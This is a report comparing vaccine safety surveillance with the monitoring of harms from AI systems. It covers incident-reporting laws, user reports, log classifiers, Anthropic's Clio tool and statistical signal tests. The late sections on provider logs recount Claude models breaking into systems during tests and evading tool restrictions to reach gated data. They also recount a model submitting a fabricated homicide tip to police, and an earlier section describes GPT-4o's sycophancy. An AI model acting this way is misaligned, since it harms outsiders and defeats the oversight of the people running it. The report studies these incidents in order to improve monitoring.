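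Providers hear from users through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat assistants. A thumbs-down may mean that a reply was dull, wrong or dangerous. A user who enjoys being flattered has no reason to press it. Only the user can press the buttons, though a parent or partner may be the first to notice that something is wrong.

People still report problems that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Monitoring software should work best on technical faults in a cloud service, so it probably detects a smaller share of the harm that happens in somebody's home.

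### Three legal duties

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have required some companies to report the worst incidents to a public authority. The table gives the start dates in the laws as originally passed.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | 2 August 2026 |
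| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
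| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours, according to the governor's office when she signed the act | 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, so providers should check which date now applies. The Commission has published a separate template for reporting serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. New York's legislators first planned to cover only incidents causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, but later adopted California's definition.

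Unlike VAERS, which asks for reports regardless of cause, these laws mostly make reporting depend on causation. Under the EU definition, an incident has to "lead to" a death, and California's wording is similar. The company must therefore judge whether its product was responsible before it knows whether it has to report. With vaccines, somebody else makes that judgement after the report is filed. A provider that honestly doubts whether its chatbot contributed to a suicide may report nothing, and if ten such cases are spread across several providers, no authority will see them together.

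California's definition would probably exclude that suicide in any case. None of its four categories fits one person's death after months of conversation, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The fourth category, unusually, covers a model that deceives its developer even if nobody is harmed, so the law requires developers to report a kind of near miss.

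### News stories tested against compulsory reports

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and their mileage every year. This gives researchers a rare chance to check counts based on news stories against a more complete record. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using 75 self-driving car incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025. On average, 170 days passed between an incident and its report.

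In the period the two records share, which starts in January 2019, the database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in perfect proportion. Allowing for a two-month delay in the news raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could still be chance, so slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch.

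Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months of each record into six phases, such as "rare" and "rapid expansion". The two records put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, against the 9.7% expected by chance. The standard measure of agreement, kappa, subtracts chance from both the result and the maximum:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

For comparison, the people who judged whether database entries described self-driving car injuries reached 0.56. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but its dates span 74.)

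The phase test was somewhat harsh. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, and these were all assigned to the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV record never entered that phase because collisions occurred every month, so fewer than half of the months could have matched. The database also included some Tesla crashes, in which a human driver was meant to be supervising, and a few incidents outside California. But the correlation, which doesn't depend on the phases, was almost as poor. Anyone using news counts to decide whether self-driving cars were becoming more dangerous would have learned very little.

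Reading the articles was more useful than counting them. Abraham and colleagues used the articles and their own knowledge of the industry to identify what they regard as the main changes in exposure: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Because they already knew the industry's history, it is hard to say how well a panel of experts would do with an unfamiliar harm.

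News databases can also generate publicity. Abraham and colleagues recount that the AI Incident Database published a blog post describing fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) as "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a story about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale, with a headline that attributed the claim to a "study". Such a story may well lead other journalists to look for deepfake fraud, and the database then collects their articles.

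### When complaints on social media worked

In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with almost anything. Some posted conversations in which it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had failed to spot the problem before release. It had withdrawn the update by 29 April, about a week after releasing it.

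Dai and colleagues treat this as an informal version of passive surveillance. Each post was a report, and likes and reposts on Twitter (now X) added them up, so OpenAI could see a widespread fault instead of a few odd conversations. This worked because the fault, unusually, appeared suddenly, affected nearly everyone and was easy to show in a screenshot, often a funny one. It was also simple to fix, since OpenAI could go back to the previous version.

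Around the same time, people also complained on Reddit that their partners and relatives had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. These accounts reached national magazines but led to no comparably quick response. Dai and colleagues suggest that this was because the problem was harder to fix, and because a company can more easily treat the individual stories in Reddit threads and magazine features as exceptions.

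Several kinds of harm would be unlikely to spread online at all:

- **Harm the victim can't see.** A person refused a loan doesn't know how an algorithm treated similar applicants.
- **Harm the victim doesn't recognise.** Someone with a delusion that a chatbot has encouraged may be grateful to it.
- **Harm that is private or shameful,** such as a suicide attempt or a fraud.
- **Harm to a small group,** for example speakers of a language that few of the provider's staff can read.
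- **Harm inside an organisation,** where an agent's mistake may be a trade secret.

Slow harms are at a disadvantage too, just as they are in VAERS. It's also hard to take a screenshot of a gradual change.

### Three designs for a reporting system

Dai and colleagues propose a permanent system, which they call aggregated individual reporting, to do what Twitter did by accident. People affected by a particular AI system submit reports about it, an administrator combines them over time, and certain patterns trigger action. VAERS is one of their models. Their counterexample is the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards each complaint to the bank concerned and requires the bank to respond. Individual customers get an answer. Outside researchers have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation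 that has come from looking at them together.

The provider, an organisation that uses the AI system or an outsider could run the reporting scheme. A provider knows when it changed its model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore what it learns. An outsider can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but often sees only the reports. An organisation that uses the system may be a good compromise. Dai and her colleagues grouped clinicians' comments on an AI "scribe" that writes up medical appointments, and found types of error that could endanger patients. The hospital could then warn its staff and press the supplier for a correction.

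Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, want a reporting system run by or with government. After comparing 11 US systems in medicine, transport and digital security, they recommend requiring AI developers to report a short list of severe events and letting everyone else report anything. Reports would go to the agency already responsible for the field, such as the FDA for medical devices. A company that reported promptly would be safe from punishment unless it had been wilfully negligent. This idea comes from aviation, where pilots who submit confidential reports to NASA gain some protection from penalties. Their comparison lists VAERS as voluntary outside emergencies, but manufacturers and doctors have standing duties to report, which makes it a hybrid much like the one they propose. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report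 on Frontier AI Policy*, also support adverse event reporting, partly because regulators may already have the powers to deal with many of the harms it uncovers.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, focus on outside researchers and others who discover flaws. They propose a standard report form, disclosure programmes that legally protect people who test systems in good faith, and a way to send each report to every company that may have the same flaw. VAERS has no real equivalent to this sharing of reports, which matters for AI because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats another's. Dai and colleagues would reuse much of this but think it insufficient alone, because disclosure programmes usually handle reports one at a time, and a strange conversation may not qualify as a flaw until it is considered with a thousand similar ones.

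### Cost, false reports and privacy

Gailmard and colleagues want to start with a narrow list of severe events, because a broad duty to report would leave officials with too many trivial reports to read. They would also extend existing agencies' systems instead of building new ones. But a short list can contain only harms that somebody has thought of, so discovering new ones depends on the voluntary reports, which will be the most numerous and the least complete. Independent reporting systems also have trouble surviving. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension that exposed underpayment of drivers and no longer exists.

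Dai and colleagues worry more about false reports. People who dislike a company could flood it with complaints, as happens with online reviews, and users may complain mainly because a filter blocked explicit material. They reply that the scale of the problem can be known only by running a system, and that an administrator can verify a sample of reports or use statistical methods that tolerate uneven reporting. This is reasonable, but combining reports protects better against scattered mistakes than against an organised campaign, which is designed to look like a pattern. Providers can check a reported conversation against their own logs in seconds, whereas VAERS staff may have to request records from a hospital.

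That check also makes privacy difficult, because the full conversation is the most useful part of a report and often the most intimate. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names. Gailmard and colleagues recommend using confidential channels and publishing anonymised summaries. Dai and colleagues leave open whether a report must include the conversation. Voluntary reporting at least lets users decide what to share, although a parent who sends in a child's conversation is deciding for the child. Full anonymity would go too far for serious cases, because investigators could not ask the person who reported what happened afterwards.

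Dai and colleagues said in June 2026 that they knew of no reporting system of the kind they described in mainstream use for AI, so the share of harms such a system would capture is still unknown. A provider could estimate it with the method Miller and colleagues used for vaccines, dividing the rate of reports by the rate of harmful conversations in its own logs. It would first have to find those conversations without relying on complaints.

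## Searching the provider's own records

Vaccine investigators search medical records to find cases that nobody has reported. An AI provider can search its logs in a similar way. The logs record what the product did in far more detail than a medical record describes a vaccination, but they seldom show what happened to the user afterwards.

### How the Vaccine Safety Datalink works

The Vaccine Safety Datalink is a partnership between the CDC and 13 US healthcare organisations, 11 of which supply data. It began in 1990 with about 6 million people and now covers more than 12 million, according to the National Academies' *Vaccine Risk Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025). Each organisation records which vaccines its members have had and when, along with their later diagnoses and hospital stays. Investigators link each person's vaccination records to their medical records.

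To check whether a new vaccine causes Guillain-Barré syndrome, for example, investigators count the members who received the vaccine and the cases diagnosed among them in the next six weeks. They then compare that rate with the rate among unvaccinated members, or among the same people at other times. They repeat the comparison every week for a list of diseases chosen in advance, so a problem can show up within weeks of a vaccine's introduction. They also use data-mining software to look for unexpected patterns.

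Even 12 million people are too few to detect some rare harms. Suppose every member received the vaccine from the earlier invented example, which added one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million doses. About 14 members would develop the syndrome within six weeks anyway, and the vaccine would add 12. If only a quarter of members received the vaccine, it would add 3 cases to the 3 or 4 expected, and chance could easily explain the difference. The National Academies conclude that harms rarer than 1 in 100,000 need larger collections of records, often from several countries.

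The diagnoses can also be wrong. Buttery and Clothier note that the accuracy of hospital codes varies between diseases and health systems, so investigators sometimes read the original notes to see whether a patient meets the case definition. They can do this within a single healthcare organisation, but often not in a national database.

### Complete logs, missing outcomes

The provider of a chat assistant can keep every message and reply, with the time and the model version, so it knows the exposure almost perfectly. But it has no equivalent of the medical record. If someone stops writing after a conversation about suicide, the log looks the same whether that person recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. Providers therefore count bad responses instead of injured people, as in the earlier calculation of trends in self-harm conversations.

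Agents are a partial exception. When an agent deletes a database, the log contains the command and probably the error messages that followed. But when it sends an email or fills in a form, the log usually ends there, and any record of the consequences is in somebody else's system.

A provider could ask its users what happened. For COVID-19 vaccines, the CDC set up V-safe, a phone-based system that asked people about their health at intervals after a dose. Buttery and Clothier explain that such systems quickly measure common reactions but are poor at finding rare or delayed ones, because the samples are too small and people stop answering. A chatbot provider would have plenty of people to ask, but the worst-harmed users would be the least likely to reply.

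### Classifiers and clusters

Providers search conversations mainly with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". Sidhu and colleagues describe a layered system in which fast classifiers screen messages and replies as they pass, slower and more thorough ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and further monitors periodically check the accumulated logs.

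A classifier looks for harms that somebody has already described. To find others, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built a tool called Clio that groups similar conversations without a list of topics. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a string of numbers representing its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
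3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and description.
4. Clio arranges the groups, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. In a test with 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measured how well Clio sorts topics, and invented conversations may be tidier than real ones, so the result is weak evidence of how well Clio would find a harm.

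Clio's successes have involved patterns across many conversations. It found a group of accounts all asking Claude for search-engine keywords on one subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. The company also used Clio to look for unexpected problems in October 2024, after it released a model that could operate a computer.

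Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a model rate how worrying conversations were, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with the share the classifiers had flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation, and flagged only 31% of a group of unrestrained role-play conversations. This comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it could not reveal a harm that both the model and the classifiers missed.

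Clio is much less suited to rare harms, as its developers acknowledge. To protect privacy, it normally discards small groups of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of "small". A harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about 10 times in a sample of a million, and Clio would discard a group that small. Anthropic removes the minimum group size when it uses Clio for safety investigations. Even then, 10 unusual conversations might be scattered among larger groups instead of forming their own.

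### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. The table gives the figures from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
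| Unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Among the roughly 850 million people using ChatGPT each week by December 2025, these small percentages would amount to nearly 1.3 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent and about 600,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong in more than one row.

OpenAI defined the categories in written guides, which outside mental health experts reviewed. The guides describe the signs of each problem and what a good or bad reply looks like. The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

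The published validation mostly concerns the model's replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists assessed more than 1,800 of them and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. Their ratings don't show how often OpenAI's detection system was right about the user, and the company gave no error rates for it. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably for such rare events.

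A short calculation shows how large the effect could be. If the system catches a share s of the people who really show the signs and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, the true share p is:

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Suppose 0.15% is the share of users flagged, and the system catches 80% of true cases. If it wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the other users, the true share is about 0.13%. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, the true share is about 0.06%. An improvement in the system could therefore halve or double the published figure with no change among the users. OpenAI says future figures may not be comparable with these for that kind of reason. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, since many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot.

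### Why most flags are wrong

False flags become a bigger problem when staff have to act on individual conversations. Suppose 10 million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones, and a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

The share of correct flags depends mostly on how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless conversations:

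| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |

Catching all harmful conversations instead of 90% of them would add only 100 correct flags. A stricter classifier raises fewer false flags but usually misses more real cases.

Providers can address this with a second review. Suppose a slower and better classifier examines the 10,900 flagged conversations, keeps 95% of the real cases and lets through 2% of the false ones. That leaves 855 real cases and 200 false ones, so 81% of the remaining flags are correct. At five minutes per conversation, staff would need about 90 hours to read them all, rather than 900 for the original flags. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both mistake a Dungeons & Dragons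 game for a plan for violence, the second review will remove few of the errors.

Neither stage can recover the 100 harmful conversations that the first classifier missed. The provider can estimate how many there are by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but the sample has to be very large. A sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 harmful conversations on average, so reviewers would probably find none. If they do find none, the rule of three implies that up to 1 in 3,300 unflagged conversations could still be harmful, which would mean 3,000 missed cases and a classifier that catches only 23% of harmful conversations.

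Concentrating on conversations that the classifier nearly flagged is more efficient. If 90 of the 100 missed cases are among the 100,000 conversations with the next-highest scores, reading a random 10,000 of those would turn up about 9, and multiplying by 10 gives a good estimate of the 90. A provider should still read some conversations chosen at random from the full set, because a harm that the classifier wasn't built to detect could have any score.

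The provider can also check its classifier against user complaints. If users report 50 harmful conversations and the classifier had already flagged 45 of them, it probably catches about 90% of conversations like those. It may catch a smaller share of all harmful conversations, because users tend to report obvious failures. Monitors do miss some problems. In the cloud-service study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents.

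Anthropic searched its records in 2026 after Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In September it disclosed a fourth, which the first search had missed because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%). In the second stage, Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. In this case, the choice of which records to search mattered at least as much as the accuracy of the review.

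### A false tip to the police

A month later, another disclosure by Anthropic showed how long an incident can go unnoticed even in a company's own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee
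- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact and that it has notified each agency.

The case that attracted the most attention occurred on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's submitted message, which claimed a possible sighting of someone "matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions had prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

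The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police first learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the event. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

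This incident should have been fairly easy to find, because it happened in the company's own test, where user privacy was not an obstacle, and the transcript contained the whole message. But agents normally fill in forms, and the message was polite and plausible. To recognise the harm, a monitor would have had to notice that the form went to the police and that the model could not have seen anyone. The website's operators had a copy of the tip but no reason to connect it with Anthropic. Investigators using the Vaccine Safety Datalink routinely match vaccination records with medical records, but nobody matched the transcript with the tip for nearly 12 weeks.

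A monitor for agents could start with a list of actions that affect outsiders, such as sending messages, submitting forms and making payments, and review a sample of those actions even when nothing looks wrong. That would probably have found the false tip sooner than searching for harmful language.

### Privacy and missing conversations

Protecting privacy is harder when searching for rare harms than when studying general trends. When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude, the tool removes private details at several stages. Tamkin and colleagues checked the results from 5,000 conversations and found no private information in any group description. But for safety investigations, Anthropic switches off some of these protections, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. It would be difficult to investigate a single suspected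 case without this access.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink deals with part of this problem by leaving the records where they are. Each healthcare organisation runs the analysis on its own computers and releases only totals, which the investigators combine. AI providers could similarly agree on a definition of, say, a conversation that encourages self-harm, and each could count the matches in its own logs and publish the total without sharing the transcripts. They would also need to test their classifiers on the same set of examples, or differences between their totals might only reflect differences between the classifiers.

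Buttery and Clothier report that surveys and citizens' juries have found strong public support for linking health records to monitor vaccine safety. That support may not extend to linking people's chatbot conversations to their medical records, which a true equivalent of the Datalink would require. A study of volunteers who had agreed to the link would be more acceptable, but it would be much smaller, and people with something to hide might not join.

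A provider cannot search every conversation with its models. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model privately, and the company receives no logs. Providers also agree to keep no data for some business customers. Other customers build their own products on a provider's model, so the evidence of a harm may be split between several companies.

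The Datalink also leaves out most Americans, and the National Academies note that it doesn't represent every region or group. But a vaccine probably affects people outside it in much the same way. AI conversations missing from a provider's logs are more likely to differ from the logged ones, since one reason to run a model at home is to avoid being monitored. A provider could therefore see a harm decline in its logs because the people involved had moved elsewhere. Reports from the public and surveys of the whole population would be the main ways to notice this.

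### Access for outsiders

Healthcare organisations hold the records in the Datalink, and vaccine manufacturers don't control them. The CDC coordinates the work, and outside researchers can propose studies to a research committee. Approved studies run under a data-sharing agreement and release only totals.

With AI, the company whose product is under suspicion usually holds the evidence, decides what to search for and chooses what to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that providers have a commercial reason to keep usage data private even when publishing it would serve the public, because competitors could use it to learn about the providers' customers. Anthropic has published Clio's methods and some results, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed figures and incidents that reflect badly on them. But an outsider can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has found nothing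 or has not looked.

After the break-ins during its security tests, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. METR can examine transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to any extension. It soon proved useful. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed. But the agreement covers a particular set of incidents at one company, and Anthropic entered it voluntarily. A permanent arrangement like the Datalink's would let researchers search the logs before an incident had made the news.

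## Telling a signal from coincidence

To find out whether a vaccine may be causing a disease, investigators estimate how many cases would occur without the vaccine and check whether the actual count is too high to be coincidence. If it is, they have a signal, which justifies a closer look but doesn't show that the vaccine is the cause. The same comparison works for an AI system if someone knows how often the harm happens without it. That rate is fairly well known for car crashes, but not for most harms that chatbots might cause.

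### Observed and expected cases

Bell's palsy is a sudden weakness on one side of the face that usually clears up within weeks or months. It has come under suspicion after several vaccines, including CoronaVac. Suppose that 20 people in 100,000 develop it each year, and that investigators follow a million people for 21 days after a dose. Together those people contribute about 57,500 person-years (1,000,000 × 21/365), so the expected number of cases is:

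57,500 × 20 / 100,000 = 11.5

If doctors find 25 cases, that is 2.2 times the expected 11.5. If that estimate is right, chance alone would produce 25 or more cases in only about 1 in 2,700 such groups, so coincidence is a poor explanation.

The calculation also depends on the risk window. Mussatto, Sokol and Alapati (2022), in *Bell's palsy following COVID-19 vaccine administration in HIV+ patient*, describe an inactivated influenza vaccine given as a nasal spray in Switzerland in 2000–01. Recipients had roughly 19 times the usual risk of Bell's palsy, but cases were most common 31 to 60 days after the dose. Investigators who stopped counting at 21 days would have missed many of them.

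Before the pandemic, drug companies mostly made this comparison after something else had raised a suspicion. According to *Challenges and Innovations in Pharmacovigilance and Signal Management During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the European Medicines Agency expected COVID-19 vaccine makers to use it to find new signals, largely because the volume of reports was unprecedented. Many individual reports also contained too little detail for a doctor to judge them, but the total number of reports could still be compared with a background rate.

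### Why weekly checks need a stricter test

Each weekly check of the data is another opportunity for a false alarm. If investigators ran a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on 52 separate weeks of data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. In practice each week's total includes the earlier weeks, so the results are correlated and the true figure is lower, though still several times the intended 5%.

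The Vaccine Safety Datalink deals with this by using the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, set out in detail. The test compares two explanations for the observed number of cases, c. One is that the vaccine has no effect and the expected number is μ. The other is that the vaccine has raised the rate by whatever factor fits the data best, which is c/μ. If cases occur independently, the probability of seeing c of them when the average is m is e^(−m) mᶜ / c!. Dividing the probability under the second explanation by the probability under the first, and taking the natural logarithm, gives:

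statistic = c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

The formula applies when c is larger than μ. Otherwise the statistic is zero. For 25 cases against 11.5 expected:

25 × ln(25/11.5) − (25 − 11.5) = 19.4 − 13.5 = 5.9

Since e^5.9 is about 370, the data are about 370 times as probable if the vaccine multiplied the rate by 2.2 as they are if it left the rate unchanged.

Investigators compare the statistic at each check with a critical value chosen before they start. The critical value depends on how long they plan to continue, measured by the number of cases they would expect by the end if the vaccine were harmless. Kulldorff and Silva's critical values are 3.51 for a plan that ends at 12 expected cases, 3.63 for 20 and 3.82 for 50. Each keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 5%. The statistic of 5.9 for 25 cases exceeds all three values, so it would be a signal.

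The stricter test requires more cases before investigators can declare a signal. If they looked at the data only once, when 11.5 cases were expected, 18 cases would be enough. Under the plan that ends at 50 expected cases, they would need 23 at that point. But the plan lets them stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Kulldorff and Silva calculate that if the vaccine doubled the risk, this plan would almost certainly detect it, on average when about 9 cases were expected. In the Bell's palsy example, that is after about 780,000 people have been vaccinated and followed for three weeks. If the vaccine raised the risk by half, the plan would detect it 80% of the time, on average after 1.8 million people.

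A single early case can also trigger a signal. With a critical value of 3.82, one case of Bell's palsy among the first 700 people would be enough. Kulldorff and Silva suggest requiring at least three to six cases before signalling, which allows a lower critical value later. When the true risk was doubled and monitoring was planned to end at 20 expected cases, raising the minimum from one case to six increased the chance of detection from 92% to 95% and slightly shortened the average time to a signal.

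The test corrects for repeated checks on one disease, but not for monitoring several diseases. Investigators who monitor 15 diseases, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 54% chance of at least one false alarm if the diseases are independent. They can demand stronger evidence for each disease, which delays the detection of real harms, or accept some false alarms and investigate them.

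### When the background rate is wrong

The test treats the expected number as known exactly, but published background rates vary considerably. Mussatto and colleagues give the usual range for Bell's palsy as 15 to 25 per 100,000 person-years. *Bell's palsy and influenza(H1N1)pdm09 containing vaccines* found a rate of 38.7 in the records of British family doctors. The table shows how these differences affect the test result for the same 25 cases.

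| Background rate per 100,000 person-years | Expected cases | Observed ÷ expected | Test statistic | Signal at 3.82? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 10.2 | Yes |
| 20 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 5.9 | Yes |
| 25 | 14.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 | No |
| 38.7 | 22.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | No |

The result goes from a strong signal to nothing unusual even though the number of patients stays the same. The range of background rates is far wider for older people. *Characterising the background incidence rates of adverse events of special interest* (Li, Ostropolets and colleagues, 2021) cites rates of Bell's palsy in people over 65 that run from 4.6 in Italian data to 174 in American data. In a million vaccinated people of that age, we would expect about 3 cases at the Italian rate and 100 at the American one.

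Some of this variation comes from differences in method, so Li and colleagues ran an identical analysis on 13 databases from eight countries, covering 127 million people. The rates still varied. Among women aged 65 to 74, recorded deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg) ranged from 387 to 1,443 per 100,000 person-years. Five of the databases held only primary care records, without hospital admissions, but they found no consistent pattern explaining which databases had high rates. They recommend taking the observed and expected cases from the same database, so that its peculiarities affect both.

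The choice of background rate matters even more for rarer diseases. Gandhi-Banga, Serradell and colleagues (2025) give the example of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, in *Background incidence rates from electronic healthcare databases for vaccine safety monitoring*, a review written mostly by current and former vaccine company staff. If people receive 5 million doses and investigators use a 42-day window, 4 to 6 cases would be statistically significant with the lower rates from a European project, but it would take 8 to 11 with the higher rates from the same project. A company could therefore make a signal lose statistical significance by choosing a higher, equally official rate. Gandhi-Banga and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis across the range of plausible rates, which at least makes the choice visible.

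An overall rate can also hide a harm to one group. The same review reports that the total number of cases of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after mRNA COVID-19 vaccines was no higher than expected. An excess appeared only when investigators separated the cases by age and sex, and it was mainly in young men after a second dose.

A comparison can mislead even when the observed and expected cases come from the same database. *Association between covid-19 vaccination, SARS-CoV-2 infection, and risk of immune mediated neurological events* counted Bell's palsy in the 21 days after a first dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine. British records showed 117 cases where 164.5 were expected, and Catalan records showed 27 where 82.6 were expected. The vaccine is unlikely to have prevented two-thirds of the Catalan cases. The Global Vaccine Data Network points out that people made far fewer healthcare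 visits for other conditions during the pandemic, so mild illnesses may have gone unrecorded. But Catalan cases after the Pfizer vaccine were much closer to the expected number, at 86%, so the two vaccines may also have gone to different kinds of people. Whatever the reason, a vaccine that doubled the risk under those conditions could still have shown fewer cases than expected.

### When the reports are incomplete

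When reporting is voluntary, missing cases can hide a signal. If 25 people develop Bell's palsy in a month when 11.5 cases are expected, but only half of the cases are reported, investigators see 12 or 13, and a doubling of the risk looks normal.

Investigators could multiply the expected number by the share of cases they think people report, but that share is seldom known. If it varied as widely for Bell's palsy as for anaphylaxis in VAERS (13% to 76%), the expected number of reports would be anywhere from 1.5 to 8.7. Ten reports would be alarming if investigators expected 1.5, but unremarkable if they expected 8.7.

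The number of people exposed may be uncertain too. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* notes that for drugs it usually comes from sales data, and describes the whole comparison as "a crude exercise". An excess that appears despite many missing reports deserves attention once duplicates and mistaken diagnoses have been removed. The lack of an excess is much weaker evidence.

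### Harms that the vaccine cannot have caused

More data would reduce the effect of chance, but it wouldn't correct a background rate that is wrong for the people who had the vaccine. Researchers can measure this kind of error by running the analysis on diseases that the vaccine almost certainly doesn't cause, known as negative controls. If the method is sound, about 5% of them should produce a false alarm.

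In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022) used US health records to test the 2009 swine flu vaccine against 93 negative controls, which are conditions the vaccine is not believed to cause, including hepatitis C and a bruised toe. For each condition, they compared the rate in the 28 days after vaccination with the rate in the previous year, adjusting for age and sex, and repeated the test every month for nine months.

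| Adjustment | False alarms among the negative controls |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| Sequential test only | 18.3% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% |
| Both | 5.4% |

The sequential test alone left more than three times the intended number of false alarms. Using the negative controls to calibrate the test made a bigger difference. Schuemie and colleagues estimate how far the results for the negative controls typically stray from a ratio of 1, beyond what chance would explain. They then require the result for the suspected harm to stand out from that spread.

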